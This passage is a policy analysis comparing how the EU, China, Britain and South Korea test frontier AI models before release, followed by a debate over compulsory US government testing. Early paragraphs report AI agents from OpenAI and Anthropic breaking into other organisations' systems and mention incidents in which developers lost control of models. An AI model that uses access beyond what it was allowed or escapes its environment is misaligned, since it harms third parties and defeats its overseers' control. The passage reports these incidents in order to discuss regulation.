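AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office prepared for August by adding 38 staff to monitor companies, from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its work on testing, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These are modest additions for such broad powers, since the British institute has a larger technical staff but no rules to enforce. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with the companies and will use its powers if those are not enough.

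The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. One set of requests concerned safety, including security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so much of this first round did not concern dangerous abilities.

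OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, could not independently confirm the report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said publicly that requests went to developers of the most advanced models and cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

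Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the company did not intend to release some of the models it was training, so it has a plausible defence. The Commission could reply that an attack on a real company's servers counts as testing in real-world conditions. But that exception seems to have been written for planned trials, and the attack was unplanned.

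The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on sale when the test took place. The Commission could also argue that the Act requires adversarial testing, so the law must cover at least part of how a company conducts those tests. But if the lawyers are right, Europe has the same gap over internal use that the draft SAFE AI Act is meant to close in the United States.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. In October, Mondaq still described such evaluations as something to expect. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to one, because the Commission can open an evaluation if the answers are inadequate. Until it does, nobody can say how well the Commission tests models or whether companies will resist its demands.

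### China's assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening certain services to the public. These are services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot fits this description because it answers anyone's questions about politics and news. The filings go to registries run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*).

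The company does most of the testing, or hires someone to do it, and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the file and can question the model themselves before the central office makes the final decision. To offer Heron to the Chinese public, Larkfield would have to prepare a bank of test questions, record Heron's answers and wait for the filing to be accepted.

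TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from February 2024, sets the test requirements. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In a sample, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on this document, took effect in November 2025.

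The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, and American and European rules lack one. It stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The permitted questions include subjects such as China's political system and history, so a chatbot has to give acceptable answers about politics instead of avoiding it.

The first group of risks on the list covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. It also includes terrorism and violence. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The document mentions help with biological weapons and malicious software only in a general warning about longer-term risks, and it sets no test or pass mark for either. Carvao describes the Chinese system as closely tied to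 information control.

The pass marks show how different that purpose is from weapons testing. If Heron gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions about politics, discrimination and consumer rights, it would still pass. The authorities may consider that tolerable in a chatbot they can correct later, but it would be far too lax a standard for instructions on growing a virus. A 95 per cent refusal rate would let through about one forbidden question in 20, and the test uses ordinary questions rather than the jailbreaks a determined attacker would try.

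The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model for research or internal use does not have to file it, and it is unclear whether published weights count as a "service". A Chinese open-weight model can therefore worry American testers even if its developer has broken no Chinese rule on testing.

Chinese officials have paid more attention to these dangers since 2025. The second version of a government-backed AI safety framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the possibility that AI could help people with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, and China seems to have no binding rule that requires developers to test models for these dangers before release.

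*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the China-based World Internet Conference, goes further. It recommends dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set the danger thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. Staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and Chinese research institutes contributed. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. The report does not represent the position of the Chinese government or the companies, but it suggests that specialists in China and Europe could agree on much of what to test.

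### Britain's institute without a law

No act of Parliament defines the British institute's powers, so Larkfield could refuse to give it access to Heron and still sell the model in Britain.

In its manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won, the Labour Party promised to change this with binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but did not announce a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body independent of ministers.

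No such law has followed, and the institute has moved closer to ministers. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government abolished the technology department and placed the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The change may get its warnings to the prime minister faster, but it also shows how much the institute depends on the government of the day, which can move it, rename it or cut its budget without asking Parliament to change its legal duties.

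In practice, the institute gets better access than its legal position would suggest, as its long work on Anthropic's filters and its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. A law requiring access would have to guarantee similar conditions, and a badly written one might secure less access than the institute gets now.

The companies have reasons to cooperate. The institute finds flaws they can fix before launch, employs people with scarce skills, and can't fine anyone for what it discovers. A developer may be franker with the institute than with the European Commission, which could use the same information in a case against it. Developers would have less reason to be frank if Parliament let the institute punish them, though a law could require access and leave enforcement to a different body.

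But the institute's record mainly covers companies that want to be tested, and a developer that expected a bad result would have good reason to decline. Companies choose when the institute gets a model, which version it sees and how long it has. Washington's request to test new models first may also shorten that time. If a test went badly, the institute could warn the company and the government, but no frontier-testing law lets either the institute or the government stop the release.

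### South Korea, and the duties compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the government. The safety article does not expressly require red-teaming or let officials test the model before release, though such risks are hard to assess without tests.

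The table sorts the four systems by what a developer must do before and after it releases a model.

| | Self-testing duty | Access duty | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, to the state of the art, for models with systemic risk | Yes, if the Commission demands access | No prior approval; the Commission can seek restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| China | Yes, mainly on content, for services that could influence public opinion | Yes, officials can question the model during the filing process | Yes, the company must complete the filing before public launch |
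| Britain | None | None; the institute tests by agreement | None |
| South Korea | Risk assessment required, with no express duty to red-team | None for testing before release | None |

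## Should government testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue mainly that a voluntary system misses the developers who most need testing, because a company that expects a bad result can opt out. Opponents argue mainly that officials with the power to hold back a model would use it slowly, secretly or for political ends. That objection is to government conditions on a model's release, so it applies much less to a law that only requires developers to give access for testing.

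### Developers who stay out

The Congressional Research Service warned in July 2026 that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, which also builds frontier models.

Companies have also been slow to provide the access they promised. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, several agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test a model before release. CAISI has not announced a minimum period of access, so a company could end a test early without visibly breaking a promise.

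Opponents can reply that the British institute later got excellent access without any law, and that most of the leading American developers now cooperate. But a good record among volunteers is weak evidence about companies that don't volunteer. Suppose ten companies each have a new model, and one model is dangerous. If only the other nine companies volunteer, CAISI can truthfully report that every model it tested was safe.

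### The cost of being careful

Suppose a company expects its new model to bring in $2 billion a year. If it delays the launch by 30 days for a government test, it gives up about $164 million in revenue, and a rival that skips the test might permanently win some of its customers. If the law required the test, both companies would have to wait.

Competition of this kind may also weaken what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured a model's risk against competitors' models, which would let the whole industry lower its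 standards.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and some companies may do more in practice. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could promise much more without waiting for new methods.

A developer can avoid much of the $164 million loss by submitting its model early, whether or not testing is compulsory. A stronger objection to compulsory testing is that a general duty also imposes costs on companies whose models turn out to be harmless, and nobody can identify those companies before the test.

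### Clearances, and results that nobody has to act on

Representative Josh Gottheimer's point that outside testers lack security clearances bears on who should do the testing, not whether it should be compulsory, because the government can already run classified tests with a willing developer.

A better argument for compulsion is that nobody has to act on what the testers find. A law would add little when the repair is quick, as it was with ChatGPT Agent, but it could matter when the remedy is a long delay. A law that only required developers to give testers access wouldn't help in that case.

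### Competition with China

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A compulsory review could delay American models while Chinese developers kept working.

How much this matters depends on whether the review delays development or only release. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model every four months and each one waits 30 days for a test. Customers get each model a month late, but Larkfield's engineers can work on the next one during the wait, so new models still arrive every four months. The American lead in released models shrinks by one month and then stays the same. The armed forces could also use a model while the public waited for it.

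Compulsory testing would slow development more if the law required a test before internal use, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, because developers now use their newest models to build the next ones. Lost sales would also leave less money for research. So the argument about China is weak against a short review before public release but stronger against rules that interrupt development.

A quick release also does nothing to protect the lead from theft. Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger AI rules, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, better security would protect the lead more than releasing each model a month sooner. Such theft would also be a reason not to give the government copies of the weights unless its testers needed them.

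### Agencies without enough staff

If the law made government testing a condition of release, CAISI's shortage of testers would delay products. If the law also let companies release models whenever CAISI missed its deadline, the shortage would instead make the review a formality.

Money is the easier part of this problem. On the middle estimate given earlier, testing 20 models a year would cost $9 million in staff time, or $450,000 per model. Developers spend more than $100 million training some of these models, so they could easily pay for the tests. Drug companies already pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million for each full application for a new drug. The agency should receive the fees whatever it decides, because otherwise it might hesitate to annoy the companies that fund it.

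Fees would not quickly increase the number of people who know how to test a frontier model. Congress could start by requiring tests of only the few most capable models, then extend the requirement to less capable ones as the agency hired more staff.

### Secret standards and political discretion

When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it gave no reasons and published no standard, which is what critics fear from compulsory review. Supporters of a testing law can cite the same suspension, because officials acted without such a law. A statute could require reasons, published criteria and a right of appeal.

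A statute would restrain officials only where it left them little discretion. If it required every developer above a published threshold to provide access, officials would have little say over whom to test, but much more room for favouritism in deciding whether a model had passed. The government has already retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, so companies have good reason to worry about giving the same officials another power over their products.

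The choice of agency matters too. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. Moving it to the Department of Defense or the Energy Department would reduce that conflict, but either might want to use the AI abilities it was supposed to assess.

### Large and small developers

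The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI executives who ask for regulation stand to profit from it, because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. A large company can assign 20 lawyers and engineers to a government review, while a start-up might have to stop other work.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that rules based on computing power fall on companies that can afford them, because compliance costs little compared with a very large training run. The draft Great American AI Act put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

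Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed. A small company's cheap model could then be as dangerous as Heron, and Congress would have to choose between exempting the model and burdening the company. Using public funds to pay for small developers' tests would be a sensible compromise.

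### Foreign and open-weight models

American law can apply to a foreign company that sells its model to Americans, as European law does to American companies. It is hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that only publishes the model's weights. Officials could punish American websites that host the files, but people could download them elsewhere, and a ban would hardly deter an attacker.

The government can at least control its own purchases. Another Gottheimer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, MeriTalk reports. That would protect federal networks but would not reduce the risk of someone using such a model to attack a hospital.

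Belfield proposes an international agreement under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. The agreement would take years, and China would probably try to build its own chip supply instead.

A test that covers only American models is still useful while those models are the most capable. If foreign open-weight models reach Heron's level nine months later, a finding about Heron gives hospitals and software companies up to nine months to prepare. Strengthening Heron's safeguards would also keep the ability from most people during that time. The law could cover American open-weight models too, if it required testing before release.

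### Cooperation and candour

Compulsion could make companies less candid with testers than they are with Britain's institute. A company that feared a fine might provide only what the law required and have a lawyer check every answer.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating safety reports from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

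Even if another agency imposed the penalties, CAISI would need to tell that agency when it found a model dangerous, so developers would never have complete protection. But Congress could protect informal discussions and early prototypes, and reserve penalties for companies that refused access or lied.

### The constitutional objections

No court appears to have ruled on a law that requires government tests of frontier models, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other products.

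**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

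If a law made Larkfield publish its opinion of Heron's catastrophic risk, the company could rely on the California case. It would have a weaker argument against reporting test scores. Its argument against having to give testers access to a model would be weaker still, because giving access doesn't require the company to say anything.

A release condition is more vulnerable, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. Legal scholars disagree about whether a model's answers count as speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects much AI output, largely because of the rights of the people who create and use the models. Peter Salib argues that AI output isn't protected speech, because no human is communicating the particular answer. On his view, courts could judge safety rules for models much as they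 judge safety rules for other products.

Developers of open-weight models could cite *Bernstein*, a 1999 case in which a federal appeals court held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Model weights also differ from source code because nobody can read them the way programmers read code to understand one another's ideas.

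Even if release counted as speech, a carefully written review requirement might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law because it lacked basic protections. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban, and carry the burden of proof. A 30-day limit on government review, followed by prompt review in court, would fit these requirements far better than a government review with no deadline.

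Compulsory testing could raise a Fourth Amendment objection, because the amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before facing a penalty. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, including mining and firearms sales, but AI doesn't have their long history of regulation. Congress could largely meet the objection by letting developers challenge an access demand before a judge or another neutral official.

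**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. It also held that a pesticide company had no claim to payment for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them, because the company received permission to sell its products in return. But in a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court said that being allowed to sell an ordinary product was not a special benefit that the government could offer in exchange for property.

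Larkfield could therefore argue that the government had to pay for a copy of Heron's weights. The argument would be weaker if testers used Heron on Larkfield's own computers and kept what they learned confidential. Requiring developers to give testers access, with a chance to object, looks safer than putting a condition on release on each of these constitutional questions.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

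People who want a release condition often compare AI with drugs, which companies can't sell in the United States until the FDA approves them. The comparison is useful for some parts of a testing law. The drug company has to produce the evidence, the agency reviews confidential files and can ask for more data, and both keep watching for harm after the drug goes on sale.

But a drug has a defined purpose and dose. Researchers can give it to 3,000 people with the disease, give 3,000 others a placebo and compare the outcomes. The FDA can then decide whether the benefits justify the side effects. Heron has no single purpose, and the people it might harm may never use it. If one user in ten million tried to make a weapon, a trial with 3,000 users would almost certainly not include one. Testers therefore have to imitate such a user, and their results depend on how well they do it.

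Timing is another problem. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and the clinical trials before that take years. Heron could be obsolete before a process that long ended. Developers also change their models frequently, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval.

The FDA's rules for medical devices, some of which contain AI, are a better precedent for products that change. Since late 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. Larkfield could get approval to update Heron's writing style or correct errors, and would need a new test only if the model crossed a set level of ability in biology or hacking. This would work for planned changes, but training sometimes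 gives a model unexpected abilities.

Aircraft certification is closer in one way, because the FAA also has to judge complicated machines that contain a lot of software. It checks designs against published standards, many of which engineers developed by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues warn that learning from accidents may not suit AI, because some possible harms are irreversible or global.

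Certification has also failed in ways that matter for AI. Boeing's 737 MAX was officially a modification of an aircraft from the 1960s, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking. Software that pushed the nose down contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. A testing law that approved "minor" updates with little scrutiny, or relied heavily on the developer's own staff, could repeat these mistakes.

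Belfield instead compares approving large training runs with approving rocket launches. Officials can estimate how often a rocket might fail, where debris would fall and how many people live there. They then apply a numerical limit to the expected casualties. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for Heron, so any pass mark for a model would depend much more on judgement.

### Four middle positions

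Accredited private auditors would ease the staffing problem and make it harder for one official to block a company for political reasons. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Her organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would have required developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

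Private auditors can't run most classified tests, and those whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, suggests a way to reduce that leniency. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by other inspectors. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits involve more judgement than measuring pollution, but Congress could easily adopt the same system for assigning and paying auditors.

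**Evaluators inside companies** could start testing during development, which would avoid a queue before release. A law could make permanent the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, but the evaluators would still need an employer outside the company and someone to report problems to. Their constant presence would also strengthen the objections about trade secrets and searches.

**An access duty without a release condition** would require developers to let the government test their models, but would not make release depend on the results. It would bring in developers that now stay out, while keeping any delay short. It would also avoid most of the argument over whether developers should need permission to publish. The main objection is that a developer could read a terrible report and release the model anyway. Congress could make that harder by requiring the company to answer each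 serious finding in writing. If the model later helped someone carry out an attack, that answer could become important evidence in a negligence case. The threat of a lawsuit would deter a large company more than a small one that could go bankrupt.

**A court-ordered halt**, which Anthropic proposes, would let officials stop a model only after persuading a judge. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions and from a slow agency. The FRONTIER Act would be quicker. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

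A judge can act quickly. Federal courts can already issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, which lasts up to 14 days and can normally be extended once for the same length. That would give officials up to four weeks to present their evidence on Heron. But they would need to have evidence, so a halt is of little use without an access duty. A halt would also fail to stop models like Heron if the law required the danger to be imminent.

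### What voters say they want

When polled, most American voters favour compulsory review. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters: "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" Under one option, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release"; under the other, they "would be required to submit them for government safety review" before public release.

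Sixty-five per cent chose required review, 22 per cent voluntary review and 14 per cent were unsure. Democrats preferred required review by 70 to 19 and Republicans by 62 to 24. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points, and respondents came from opt-in online panels.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. Support was lowest for "government safety testing on AI models", but still more than twice the opposition. Respondents to that question had just read arguments for and against testing, but also a list of dangers that included bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The question itself didn't mention delay, cost or what would happen if a model failed.

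The institute also asked about review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market". Respondents preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight by 68 to 20. The question didn't mention how long drug approval takes, so the result is poor evidence that voters want a process as slow as the FDA's.

Other polls also show how much the wording matters:

| Poll | What respondents considered | In favour |
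|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | Requiring companies "to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" | 76% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |

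The question in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) is about proving that a model is safe, which no test can do. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the published answers to a related question about disclosure add up to 100 per cent without a "not sure" option. If the other questions used the same format, people without a view had to pick a side, which would raise both support and opposition. The Quinnipiac question is more informative because it mentions a downside. In the same poll, 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

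In an earlier University of Maryland survey, 1,202 adults received a briefing and arguments that experts from each side had reviewed. Most found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79 per cent still supported a government test before use. The question concerned AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The result is good evidence that support for testing can survive counter-arguments, but it doesn't measure support for testing frontier models.

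Voters may also prefer someone other than the government to run the tests. In 2025 Gallup found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, while 54 per cent wanted the government to make the rules. A system of accredited auditors would fit those preferences better than a review by the NSA.

### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but President Trump can veto a testing law. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). He was talking about Democratic legislation in general, so the remark doesn't show whether he would veto a testing bill that many Republicans supported. Still, he has consistently preferred voluntary commitments.

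An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on testing models. The result gives members of Congress a reason to do something about AI, but not necessarily to make testing compulsory.

Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but that Congress is unlikely to override a veto at current levels of concern unless it weakens the rules so much that they are not very useful. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also expects vetoes, Senate procedure and disagreements among Democrats to stop many proposals. Support from a few Republicans isn't always enough. In September the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required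 developers to build in a way for people to shut down their systems.

Two Democrats likely to lead the relevant Senate committees have proposed different kinds of testing. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release. Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wrote the bill that would give the NSA access to models. But his broader plan would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying them, so he may be flexible about which agency is in charge.

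Congress can also act without passing a testing law, because its committees can hold hearings and demand documents. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) lists the voluntary review of frontier models among the likely subjects. Committees could ask for the framework that the White House finished in August but never published, and for records of which companies took part in the review. The administration might resist, and a court fight could last for months.

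A testing provision would be most likely to become law as part of a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill or one that funds the government. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to pay for a much larger CAISI, which a president who prefers voluntary testing might accept. More money would help CAISI run more thorough tests on the models it receives, but Meta and other developers without agreements could still decline to submit theirs.
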